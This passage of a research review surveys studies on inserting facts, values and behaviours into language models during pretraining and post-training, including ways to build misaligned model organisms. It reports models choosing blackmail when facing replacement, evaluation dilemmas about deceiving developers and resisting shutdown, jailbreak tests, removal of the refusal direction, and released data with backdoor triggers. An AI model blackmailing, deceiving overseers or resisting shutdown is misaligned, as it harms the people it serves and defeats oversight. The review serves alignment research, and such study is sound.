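| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Loss on general benchmarks | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.0% | 19.5% |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | Loss on general benchmarks | 16.7% | 20.3% | 23.0% | 23.5% |

At the lowest learning rate, the gain on invented facts hardly depends on which checkpoint is used. The learning rate has fallen to its minimum by the end of pretraining, so restarting the final checkpoint at 4 × 10⁻⁴ is a much bigger increase than restarting an early one at that rate. Chang and colleagues continued each checkpoint at its own scheduled rate, and they found the same result when they used one constant rate for all checkpoints.

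The measures also differ, but that can't be the main explanation, because Kim and colleagues' measure shows almost no decline at the lowest rate. They took their score after the whole run, when the model had already forgotten part of what it learned. At that final checkpoint, phrases from passages that appeared only once were less probable than before training. The use of percentages can't be the main explanation either, since the scores in the paper imply starting points that differ by only about 1% between the first and last checkpoints.

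The choice of text also contributed. When Kim and colleagues replaced the biomedical abstracts with ordinary web pages, the gap in learning between early and late checkpoints shrank from 6.4 percentage points to 3.4. The decline therefore seems to come mostly from the procedure, especially from applying a high learning rate to a network that had settled at a low one. An experimenter who resumes OLMo's own run on its own corpus should see a much smaller decline.

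Knowledge entropy and learning had a correlation of 0.94 across checkpoints, but this is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because anything that falls steadily during pretraining would correlate with a steady decline in learning. Kim and colleagues got better evidence by altering the network directly. When they scaled up the weights behind the less active half of the coefficients in the final checkpoint, the model usually learned more of the invented facts and lost less of its general ability. Damping those coefficients instead had the opposite effect.

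So the state of the network can matter, at least at the learning rate tested. The altered model still learned less than an earlier checkpoint with similar entropy, and the same change made earlier checkpoints perform worse. Scaling the weights also changes the size of later updates, so the improvement might not come from the broader spread of activity itself.

Part of the pattern remains even at the lowest learning rate, where the final checkpoint lost three times as much general ability as the earliest one. Inserting a fact late may therefore do more damage to the model's other abilities, even when the model learns the fact just as easily.

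### Separating the three causes

These experiments vary different things, so they don't all count as evidence about the same cause:

| Experiment | Training after insertion | Learning rate | State of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, timing runs | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Bordt and colleagues, one insertion followed over time | Differs | Same at insertion | Same at insertion |
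| Chang and colleagues, constant-rate check | Same | Same | Differs |
| Kim and colleagues, several checkpoints at one rate | Same | Same | Differs |
| Kim and colleagues, one checkpoint at several rates | Same number of steps | Differs throughout | Same |
| Kim and colleagues, altered final checkpoint | Same | Same | Changed directly |

Training after the insertion has the clearest effect, and can erase a fact completely even when the insertion is held fixed. The network's state at insertion makes little difference to how well it learns the fact at a modest learning rate, but a larger difference at a high one.

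The effect of the learning rate at insertion is the hardest to isolate. When Kim and colleagues changed this rate, they also changed the rate for all later training, which changed how much the model forgot. A cleaner test would insert Quillmere into two copies of one checkpoint at different learning rates, then continue training both at the same rate on the same text.

All this applies to a network that is already partly trained. Kim and colleagues estimate that OLMo 1B became stable after about 118,000 steps, or 15% of its training data. Pythia 1.4B, an older open model whose training ended before a comparable point, became better at learning new facts as pretraining continued.

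### Can a network tell what it learned recently?

Late insertion might also leave a trace in the model that is unrelated to the content. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, looked for one in activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of questions and answers, one set after another. The questions were about famous people under random aliases, so the model couldn't recognise anyone from pretraining. Afterwards, they asked the model a new kind of question about each alias and averaged the activations for each set.

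The six averages lay in the order of training along one direction in the network's activations. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could tell aliases in the first set from aliases in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for aliases it had not seen in its own training. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues retrained the model on one of the earlier sets, that set's average moved to the recent end, so the direction doesn't mark when a name first appeared.

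The learning rate was constant and weight decay was off, so neither can explain the ordering. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence didn't fully explain it either. But the direction reflects more than the order of training. Names the model had never seen lay at the opposite end from recent ones, and training on a set for longer moved that set further towards the recent end.

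The signal persisted through another 30 passes over all six sets mixed together. The probe's accuracy fell only to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the sets were mixed from the start, the probe did no better than guessing.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether the same signal arises in a model trained from scratch. If it does, a probe that seems to detect Quillmere in a model with late insertions might only be detecting recently learned content. An experimenter could check this by inserting equal doses of one invented company in the first half of a run and another in the second half, then testing whether the probe gives similar results for both.

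### Choosing an insertion point for facts

The amount of training still to come should matter most when choosing when to insert a fact. For values, which are a separate case, some evidence favours starting early. If Quillmere appeared only in the first quarter of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining, about 4.4 trillion tokens of other text would follow before midtraining began. Documents in the midtraining mix are followed by at most 150 billion tokens before the base checkpoint. About two thirds of the long-context data comes from the midtraining mix, so leaving the documents in that portion would keep exposing the model to them almost until the base checkpoint.

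Kim and colleagues recommend starting from a checkpoint about halfway through pretraining when adding new knowledge. This makes sense for a separate training run at a fairly high learning rate, with no further training afterwards. The recommendation is a poor reason to insert a fact halfway through a run that will continue on trillions of tokens of other text. For a late checkpoint, it is better to keep the learning rate near its scheduled value and compare the model's general ability with that of an otherwise identical model trained without the inserted documents.

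If the budget allows, the safest choice for a model organism is to spread the documents over as much of the run as possible, continuing to the end. The late exposures help the model retain the fact, and the fact's position in the run is less likely to set it apart from what the model learned from the rest of the corpus. With a smaller budget, midtraining is a reasonable substitute, but experimenters who use it should run the two-company check before trusting a probe.

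## Can behaviours and values be inserted the same way?

Experimenters can insert behaviours and values in much the same way as facts, using documents that describe how AI systems act or that contain an assistant's comments on the surrounding text. In 2026, two research groups tried this in models trained from random weights. Both groups' finished assistants chose differently from models trained without the documents, but the results conflict on whether the documents need to be there from the start.

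### How a description can shape conduct

Suppose an inserted trade-journal article reports that the AI assistant in Quillmere's order office found it had overcharged a harbour authority and told the customer at once. To predict this article well, the model has to raise the probability of "told the customer" after a description of an AI discovering its own mistake. If a later prompt begins "You are an AI assistant" and describes a similar mistake, the model uses the same expectations to continue the text, so the article about another AI affects what this one does.

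Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call these expectations the alignment prior. They define it as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt asks it to act as a particular persona. Misaligned behaviour here includes deceiving developers, seeking power and resisting shutdown. For a situation s, the prior is roughly

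P(action | "You are an AI assistant", s)

Post-training modifies this distribution, but its conversations cover only some of the situations an assistant can meet. In the others, the assistant's behaviour may depend heavily on what the base model learned in pretraining. Ordinary web text could therefore matter as well as inserted documents, since it contains many stories about murderous robots and essays about how an AI might deceive its makers.

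### Four models, four diets of text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested this by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model received unfiltered text. Another received text filtered with a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and removed most text about AI. The other two received unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AIs, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

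For the evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, with the misaligned one written to be tempting. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or make it appear to follow the specification while being loyal to the AI's own values. Every question appeared in eight prompt formats, including both orders of the answers.

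Of these questions, 2,671 came from blog posts, essays and podcasts. For each one, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents also include the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

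All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 preference pairs but no reinforcement learning. These are the shares of misaligned choices, with no system prompt for the assistants:

| Text about AI | Base model, questions with matching documents | Base model, held-out questions | Assistant, questions with matching documents | Assistant, held-out questions |
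|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Aligned examples had by far the largest effect, and more than half of it survived post-training. The model's misalignment rate rose from 9% to 13% during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to the subject matter of the safety conversations, which mostly dealt with users' requests for harmful help and hardly at all with an AI's own deception or power-seeking.

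The results for the misaligned examples are harder to explain. These examples made the base model slightly worse on the questions they matched and no worse on the held-out ones. After post-training, the model chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model did. Perhaps a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it, but nobody has tested this in these models. Adding misaligned examples throughout pretraining may therefore be a poor way to create a misaligned model organism if the model will also be post-trained.

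Much of the unfiltered model's apparent misalignment in the 45% baseline may be a failure to tell the options apart. Random guessing would give 50%, and this model had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position. When Tice and colleagues gave the same test to Ai2's finished Olmo 3 7B assistant, it chose misaligned actions 15% of the time, close to the 13% of their own best assistant. Olmo 3 had about ten times as much pretraining and a fuller post-training, so more extensive ordinary training can apparently produce a similar score.

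Average accuracy over seven capability benchmarks fell from 49% for the unfiltered assistant to 45% for the one with aligned examples throughout. Most of the drop came from two tests, school science questions (85% to 74%) and everyday physical reasoning (66% to 55%). When the same documents were added to the filtered corpus, scores on these tests stayed at 84% and 66%, but accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 35% to 24%. Because the drops were on different tests, some of the loss is probably variation between runs, but with one run per condition it's hard to say how much.

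### Inserting the examples late

Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. In that final billion, half the tokens were synthetic and the rest were replay from midtraining. Results are for the questions with matching documents:

| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Aligned examples: base model | Aligned examples: assistant | Misaligned examples: base model | Misaligned examples: assistant |
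|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
| Last billion tokens only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |

In the base models, later insertion had a stronger effect in both directions, much as it did for facts in Hubble. Post-training weakened the effects of later insertion more. The assistant given aligned examples throughout was then slightly ahead of the one given them in the last billion tokens, and well ahead of the one given them in midtraining.

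The model with examples throughout also trained on eleven times as many synthetic tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing. If early exposure had a large advantage of its own, that model should have beaten the last-billion version by more than two points. Tice and colleagues conclude that late insertion gets most of the benefit, which lets developers revise the documents without repeating pretraining. Both late versions also kept a slightly higher capability average, 47%. The late versions are clearly better for an experimenter who wants a misaligned model organism, because their bad behaviour survived post-training.

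Misalignment rates in the four main conditions stayed close to their post-training levels through another 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code. This reversed a preliminary finding, from a much shorter fine-tuning run, that some of the models drifted back to their base rates.

The aligned examples did not reliably protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned each assistant on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. All the assistants became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining condition consistently did better than the others.

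### Did the model just train on the answers?

For each question in the main set, the training data included thousands of documents about an AI making the "right" choice in a similar situation. A low misalignment rate on these questions might therefore reflect only benchmark contamination.

Tice and colleagues had held back the textbook questions for this reason, and the base model's misalignment rate fell by 34 points on those too. Memorising particular scenarios can't explain that drop. But Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same format and about the same kinds of danger, and the better answer is usually easy to recognise in both. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A model could do well on the held-out questions by learning which sort of action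 AI safety writing approves of, without changing how it behaves more widely.

A comparison of document types strengthens the objection. Tice and colleagues tried two sets of stories in midtraining. One contained public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and the other followed a virtuous entity named only by a newly created token. Both worked much less well than the targeted documents. The researchers acknowledge that similarity to the test may be the main reason. Their other explanation is that the stories are less dense. Most of a novel's tokens describe scenery and other characters, while a targeted document is almost entirely about what the AI does and why. The two explanations are hard to separate because the targeted documents were both denser and closer to the test.

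The effects were narrower on personality questionnaires, which none of the documents targeted. The base model trained with aligned examples scored lower on manipulativeness and psychopathy than the one trained on unfiltered data, but the two differed little on broader traits such as openness and agreeableness. Post-training removed most of the differences. The evidence therefore supports an effect on the kind of dilemma the documents discuss, including new examples, but only weakly supports a change in general character.

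To insert a preference for Quillmere lenses, an experimenter could write about AIs that recommend Quillmere to lighthouse keepers. The test should include tasks of a very different form, such as drafting a purchasing policy or summarising competing bids, or the same objection will apply.

### Giving the assistant a voice during pretraining

Tice and colleagues' documents describe other AIs, whereas *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) adds comments to the corpus in the future assistant's own voice. The paper starts from the persona selection model, a hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. If the hypothesis is right, adding a suitable character to the corpus should help, because post-training could then select it.

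Their corpus was 500 billion tokens of Dolma 3, the data mix behind Olmo 3. A classifier rated every document for harm, and the team annotated all those above a threshold, plus an equal amount of benign text. This came to 51.4 million documents, or about 10% of the total. For each one, a Qwen model received the text up to a random point and wrote a short first-person reflection on it. The reflections follow a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and autonomy, and cite the relevant ones. If a document described a salesman hiding a crack in a lighthouse lens, the model might write that this is wrong because ships depend on the light, and cite the article on truthfulness.

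Reflections average 53 tokens each and make up 0.55% of the training data. Each one follows the same marker that opens the assistant's turn in post-training, and this marker is excluded from the loss. The training program also prevents the rest of the document from drawing on the reflection, and numbers the later tokens as if the reflection weren't there. The model therefore processes the original text as an uninterrupted document, so the reflections disrupt it less than inserted facts do.

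The classifier was imprecise. When Claude Opus 4.6 re-rated 975 documents from the most severe category, it agreed with the classifier on only 2.7% and rated 61% benign. The half of the annotated text labelled harmful was therefore much milder than its label suggests.

Minder and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models that saw the reflections from the first token, only in the final stage, at both points, or not at all. They trained another model without reflections and computed no loss on the harmful documents. The late-only model trained on the same reflections as the model that saw them from the first token, which avoids the unequal doses in Tice and colleagues' comparison. All the models then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the answers also followed the constitution.

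Three kinds of test followed:

- 678 multiple-choice questions about which action fits the constitution, 217 of which a small reference model usually got wrong.
- Moral dilemmas that the training data never targeted. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and has to report them or hide them.
- Eight sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make an assistant comply with harmful requests.

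Reflections from the first token led to safer choices in the dilemmas and more answers that fit the constitution. The models that had them from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while all the others put learning and creativity first. The late-only model did no better on the dilemmas than the model without reflections, but it resisted jailbreaks as well as, or slightly better than, the model with reflections from the first token.

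The researchers had also trained smaller models, and some of the advantage grew with scale:

| Advantage of reflections from the first token over late-only reflections | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices in the dilemmas | About 4 points | About 19 points |
| Accuracy on the hard constitution questions | About 7 points | About 14 points |
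| Resistance to jailbreaks | None | None |

Two model sizes are too few to show a trend, and the larger runs differ from the smaller ones in training length and number of reflections as well as parameters. The scores for values also come from the probabilities the models assign to fixed options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. Minder and colleagues consider testing the method at larger scale the most important next step.

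The preliminary results from May 2026 came only from models with 1.7 billion parameters, and safety was tested mainly with five sets of jailbreaks. Early reflections seemed to protect better against jailbreaks than late ones, but some of the margins were within the error bars. The August paper used a broader set of attacks and found no such advantage at either model size. Its evidence for early insertion comes from the results on values, mainly in the 3-billion-parameter models.

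### Connecting the persona to the assistant

Putting a persona into the corpus doesn't guarantee that post-training will select it. Minder and colleagues call this connection persona binding, and tested it by keeping the post-training prompts but using the original answers from the source datasets. Without answers in the persona's style, early reflections gave no advantage on the moral dilemmas. Scores on the constitution questions and jailbreaks depended much less on the answers' style. Using the same marker for the assistant's turn in post-training as in pretraining made little difference in these experiments, although preliminary results had suggested that a different marker could cancel the protection against jailbreaks.

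A second experiment traced particular values to pretraining. The team removed every post-training conversation that cited a chosen article of the constitution, then gave the assistant prompts where that article was relevant. Averaged over five such articles, the model with early reflections still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without reflections never cited it. The same design would work for a model organism.

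Values also survived some interventions that broke refusals. When Minder and colleagues removed the activation direction that drives refusal, or changed the marker only during testing, every model became vulnerable to jailbreaks, and the models with reflections lost the most. But the models with early reflections kept their lead on values. Training the assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened values in all the models, but those with early reflections stayed ahead. The same training raised the success rate of one set of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety conversations largely prevented both kinds of loss.

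The released data includes documents about fictional-science universes, documents with backdoor triggers, and reflections that mention facts about the assistant's identity, such as its name. The team added these for experiments it later dropped, so nobody has yet reported what the models learned from them. Interpretability researchers could use the data to study this.

### Why would early values last when early facts fade?

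Facts inserted only in the first quarter of Hubble's run were gone by the end, while values inserted from the first token shaped the final assistant. Most of this contrast arises because the Hubble insertions stopped early, while the reflections and Tice and colleagues' aligned examples in the "throughout" condition continued to the last step of pretraining. The Hubble model with facts spread over the whole run is a better comparison, and it retained them too. Neither study of values includes a model that received the documents early and then trained without them, so these studies provide no evidence that early values last without further exposure.

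The amount of repetition also differed greatly. A batch in the 3-billion-parameter run contained about 200 reflections on average. Even if only half of the reflections cited an article, the average article would have come up around 730,000 times. A Hubble biography appeared at most 256 times, which left far more time for forgetting between copies. A result from the binding experiment fits this explanation. Of the five articles removed from post-training, the assistant cited all but one, and the pretraining reflections had rarely mentioned that one. Values that appear rarely in pretraining may be forgotten, as facts are.

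Continued exposure can't explain why late-only reflections failed on values, though. That model had the same number of reflections, and they were the last thing it trained on before post-training. Something about the longer exposure seems to have helped with values, whereas for facts in Hubble, concentrating the copies at the end worked better than spreading them out.

Inserting the reflections early may have let the network form representations of the values while it was still developing. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for directions in Olmo 3 7B's activations that correspond to traits such as cruelty and flattery. They had each checkpoint write text with and without a trait, then subtracted the average activations without the trait from those with it. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations made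 the trait stronger. This worked for some traits within the first 0.22% of pretraining, about 13 billion tokens, and directions from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. A model would have formed such directions long before the late-only reflections began.

This is suggestive at best. Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't insert any content, and ordinary text about cruel or flattering characters continued throughout the run, so their result has the same gap as the others. The directions also changed considerably. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, so later text could have altered them substantially.

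A less interesting explanation is that the late-only reflections were trained under worse conditions. Their learning rate was lower on average, and the loss covered only the reflections, with the surrounding documents used as context. In the runs with reflections from the first token, the model learned to predict the documents and reflections together. When Minder and colleagues removed the loss on harmful documents from a small early-reflection run, its score on the constitution questions fell almost to that of a model with no reflections. The cases aren't identical, because the late-only model had already trained on the documents, but this difference could account for some of the apparent effect of timing.

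Values may also seem more durable than facts partly because their tests detect weaker traces. A model that has forgotten a biography can't supply the email address in it, but a slight change in probability is enough to change which of two actions a model chooses. Post-training also reinforced the constitution in all of Minder and colleagues' models, while the facts in Hubble received no comparable reinforcement.

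These differences may also explain why the two groups disagree about late insertion. Tice and colleagues tested models on situations close to those in their documents, and trained on the full text of the documents even at the end. Minder and colleagues tested models on unfamiliar dilemmas, and their late stage computed loss only on the reflections. Late insertion might be enough for conduct the documents describe directly, while broader values might need longer exposure, but the training methods differ too much to be sure.

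A fair test would insert reflections only in the first half of one run and the second half of another, with the same amount of reflections and the same loss on the surrounding text in both. The same documents could include facts about an invented company, a different one in each run, repeated as often as the average value. If the values and company facts inserted early faded at the same rate under equally sensitive tests, there would be no reason to think that a model stores values more durably than facts.

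## What does post-training do to inserted content?

Documents inserted before post-training shape the finished assistant only if their effect survives instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. If it doesn't, the experimenter has gone through an early insertion without getting a model organism. Results varied across studies from 2026. In some, post-training removed most of the effect. In others the effect lasted, and in a few, later chat training brought out a trait that the documents had only described. Models mostly retained what they had learned from the documents, but whether they acted on it depended heavily on the examples in later training.

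### Blackmail before and after post-training

The clearest case of erosion comes from Nemotron Super, an open NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters. Cho, Tice and colleagues (*Constitutional Midtraining*, 2026) midtrained it on about a billion tokens, half of them ordinary pretraining text and half documents about a constitution for AIs. They trained a control model on ordinary text alone. Both models then went through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

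Their main test was a scenario in which the model works as an email agent, faces replacement and has the means to blackmail someone. The documents weren't written for this situation, so the test measures how far their effect generalises. Cho and colleagues measured the blackmail rate before instruction tuning. Nutter and colleagues later tested the released checkpoints from the other two stages, with 400 samples per model:

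| Stage | Constitution | Control | Difference | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 0% | 19% | 19 points | Cho and colleagues |
| After instruction tuning | 31.5% | 37% | 5.5 points | Nutter and colleagues |
| After reinforcement learning | 32.5% | 45% | 12.5 points | Nutter and colleagues |

The constitution model's blackmail rate rose mostly during instruction tuning, from zero to almost a third of samples. If the samples are independent, each of the last two differences has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 5.5-point difference could be chance, but the 12.5-point difference almost certainly isn't. The difference grew because reinforcement learning made the control blackmail more often, while the constitution model's rate stayed about the same. The documents therefore still had some effect at the end, though far too little to prevent blackmail.

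The first row needs some caution because a different group produced it, possibly with a slightly different set-up. A model without instruction tuning may also not be skilled enough as an email agent to carry out a blackmail plan, which would lower both rates. On three other alignment tests after instruction tuning, the constitution model averaged 94 out of 100 and the control 93, which leaves little room for any effect to show.

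The model still seems able to respond to what midtraining taught after post-training. When Nutter and colleagues added the weight change from midtraining to the control model after post-training, blackmail almost disappeared.

### A reasoning model from OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment closer to a commercial pipeline. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model it had released in 2025. It trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AIs choosing well (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same amount of text about AIs choosing badly. The third skipped this stage. None of them used replay.

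All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect. The finished models had similar scores on science questions and competitive programming, so a difference in general ability can't explain the alignment results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
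| Multiple-choice dilemmas that match the documents | Clear differences in the expected order: aligned documents, no documents, misaligned documents |
| Textbook dilemmas without matching documents | Smaller differences |
| Seven chat evaluations | Aligned and misaligned documents gave similar scores on five, and each came out ahead on one |
| Agent tasks, including scheming tests and impossible coding problems | No significant difference on average |

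The effect was therefore weaker on evaluations that resembled the documents less. Even on the matching dilemmas, the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and all three models scored much higher. In the chat evaluations, the model trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, while the model trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. More reinforcement learning improved alignment on every chat evaluation except blackmail, and outside the dilemmas it had a larger effect than the choice of documents.

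Both models with extra documents did at least as well as the model without them on every chat evaluation. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI alignment, good or bad, may make the subject more salient and so help the model learn good conduct more efficiently during reinforcement learning. But the model without extra documents skipped that stage completely instead of training on 340 million tokens of neutral text. Without a control like the one for Nemotron, we can't tell whether the benefit came partly from the extra training or from the documents' style.

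These results suggest that this may not be a reliable way to create a misaligned model organism. Documents about badly behaved AIs changed the model's answers to similar dilemmas, but had no consistent effect on its behavior as an agent. OpenAI lists a larger dose, other kinds of documents and earlier insertion as things still to try.

### Documents first, examples second

Post-training can also build on the inserted documents. A set of example conversations is usually consistent with several motives. An assistant that keeps recommending Quillmere lenses, for example, may care about quality or about supporting firms in small towns. Documents that explain the motive during pretraining might determine which one the model learns from the examples.

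Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) proposed this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. They train on documents that explain the spec, then on conversations that follow it. They reported that the documents greatly improved how the conversations generalised, and Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked this by testing the released models again. These are the rates of harmful conduct in agent scenarios:

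| Training | Qwen2.5 32B, reported | Qwen2.5 32B, re-measured | Qwen3 32B, reported | Qwen3 32B, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations only | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The effect on Qwen2.5 is very large, and the replication confirms it. On Qwen3, the conversations alone produced most of the effect, and the documents added only about 3 points when re-measured. Both starting models appear to have already been post-trained as assistants, since one is the Instruct version and the other has no published base checkpoint. If so, "midtraining" here means training before the alignment conversations, and the experiments don't show whether the documents' effect would survive a full post-training run.

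Baines and colleagues also repeated a simpler experiment from the same paper on six models. The conversations taught a liking for cream cheese, and the documents connected this taste either to affordability or to America. The researchers then tested whether the model favoured affordable or American things more generally. Such a preference might come straight from the documents, so they calculated whether documents and conversations did more together than the sum of their separate effects:

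I = T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

T is the strength of the trait. Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 20% of the time with neither kind of training, 30% with documents only, 25% with conversations only and 50% with both. The separate gains of 10 and 5 points would raise the rate from 20% to 35%. The other 15 points are I, the gain from combining the two kinds of training.

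Testing two traits in each of six models gave twelve estimates of I. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The largest was about 20 points, for affordability in Mistral Nemo, but the same model showed almost no combined effect for America. In three of the models, the America documents produced stronger pro-American sentiment without the cream cheese conversations than with them. Each estimate comes from a single training run, so some of the inconsistency may be noise, but experimenters clearly cannot count on the combined effect.

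### What Gemini knew and what it did

In *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* (June 2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team used the same order with Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a list of positive traits and generated forum threads, emails and research papers in which Gemini has them. It then generated chat examples in which the assistant shows the traits without mentioning them, and mixed these into ordinary chat training.

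Each chat example was a single exchange in which a user asks for difficult advice, but the tests took other forms. In one, the model plays a therapist whose client tries to get it to confirm his delusions. In another, an auditing model spends five turns trying to make the tested model violate a trait. Chat training improved results on all four alignment tests, and training on the documents improved results on most of them. The two effects often added up, and general ability stayed about the same.

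The documents had a much stronger effect on what the model could say about its traits. The team asked open questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored how well the answers matched the list. Models trained on the documents did far better than those with only the chat examples. But early versions could name the traits without reliably showing them in conversation, so a test that only asks a model about its values can falsely suggest that the insertion worked.

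Chat training also brings out unintended habits. To teach the model to act on its own only when appropriate, the team wrote examples in which it asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?". Such a habit would make a model organism easy to spot. The team now searches its generated data for overused patterns before training.

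### A little contrary evidence

Baines and colleagues ran the most direct test of what happens when post-training conflicts with the documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. In one set of documents, clerks follow the Charter, a list of rules about skill and fairness but not cost. In the other set, called Coin, clerks choose the cheapest crew. The team trained each base model on one of these sets, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, and then on 100 million tokens of general instruction data.

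Next, each model trained on 8,192 example assignments in which the Charter and the lowest price led to the same crew, so the examples taught the task without revealing the motive. The researchers then tested the models on assignments where the two rules led to different crews. GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, followed the Charter 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens of Charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on the same amount of Coin documents. The motive from the documents had survived general instruction tuning and shaped what the model learned from the examples.

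Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the other motive undid this. The Charter model now followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the Coin model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. Results were similar with smaller models and different amounts of documents. In conversation, though, the Charter model hardly changed. Its answers still described the rules correctly and expressed a preference for them over profit.

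The replication of *Model Spec Midtraining* shows the same sensitivity in a less artificial setting. With the documents, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful conduct rose from 6% to 31% when 2% of the conversations broke the spec, and to 67% when 20% did. The documents still helped, since without them the rate was already 65% when 2% of the conversations broke the spec. Qwen3 changed more slowly and returned to its starting rate only when 80% did. Li and colleagues published a flatter curve for Qwen2.5, but it starts at about 50%, which conflicts with the 5% they report elsewhere in the same paper.

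Later training can also weaken a behaviour by omitting it. Baines and colleagues left two of the Charter's seven rules out of the examples. Charter documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone apply them.

In another experiment, they invented a version of the Python programming language with eight unusual rules and demonstrated four of them in fine-tuning. GLM-4.5-Air's use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91%, while its use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. Fine-tuning had taught it that programs in this language look like the examples, which never used the other four rules.

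### Surviving ordinary instruction data

Most post-training data has nothing to do with the inserted content, so an experimenter needs to know whether unrelated examples are enough to erase it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested this with compassion for animals. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents that link AI assistants with concern for animals, and a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both then trained on general instruction examples. A language model graded their answers to 26 new questions about animal welfare:

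| General examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on documents did much better at first than the model trained on answers, but most of that advantage was gone after training on 2,500 unrelated examples. After 5,000, the two models no longer differed significantly. The paper still concludes that document training is more robust than training on answers, but these figures support that only for the 2,500-example run. The comparison was also uneven, because the document-trained model learned from 5.1 million tokens about compassion and the answer-trained model from 0.19 million.

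One effect did last through general instruction tuning. The model trained on animal documents still showed more compassion for humans than a model trained on documents about urban density.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from Tice and colleagues' because they inserted documents into an assistant rather than a base model. That can't be the whole explanation, because instruction tuning also greatly reduced compassion in another of their experiments, which started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

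Nutter and colleagues found that a similar value survived much better. They trained all the weights of Qwen3-14B's base checkpoint on documents about an animal-welfare trait, mixed with ordinary web text. They then trained it on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering, 40 times as many later examples as in the compassion study. The finished model still scored 46 out of 100 for expressing the trait, compared with 29 for a control whose midtraining had only web text. It also retained the background facts. When asked whether the companies and other entities invented for the documents were real, it assigned a probability of about 95% that they were, compared with 53% for the control.

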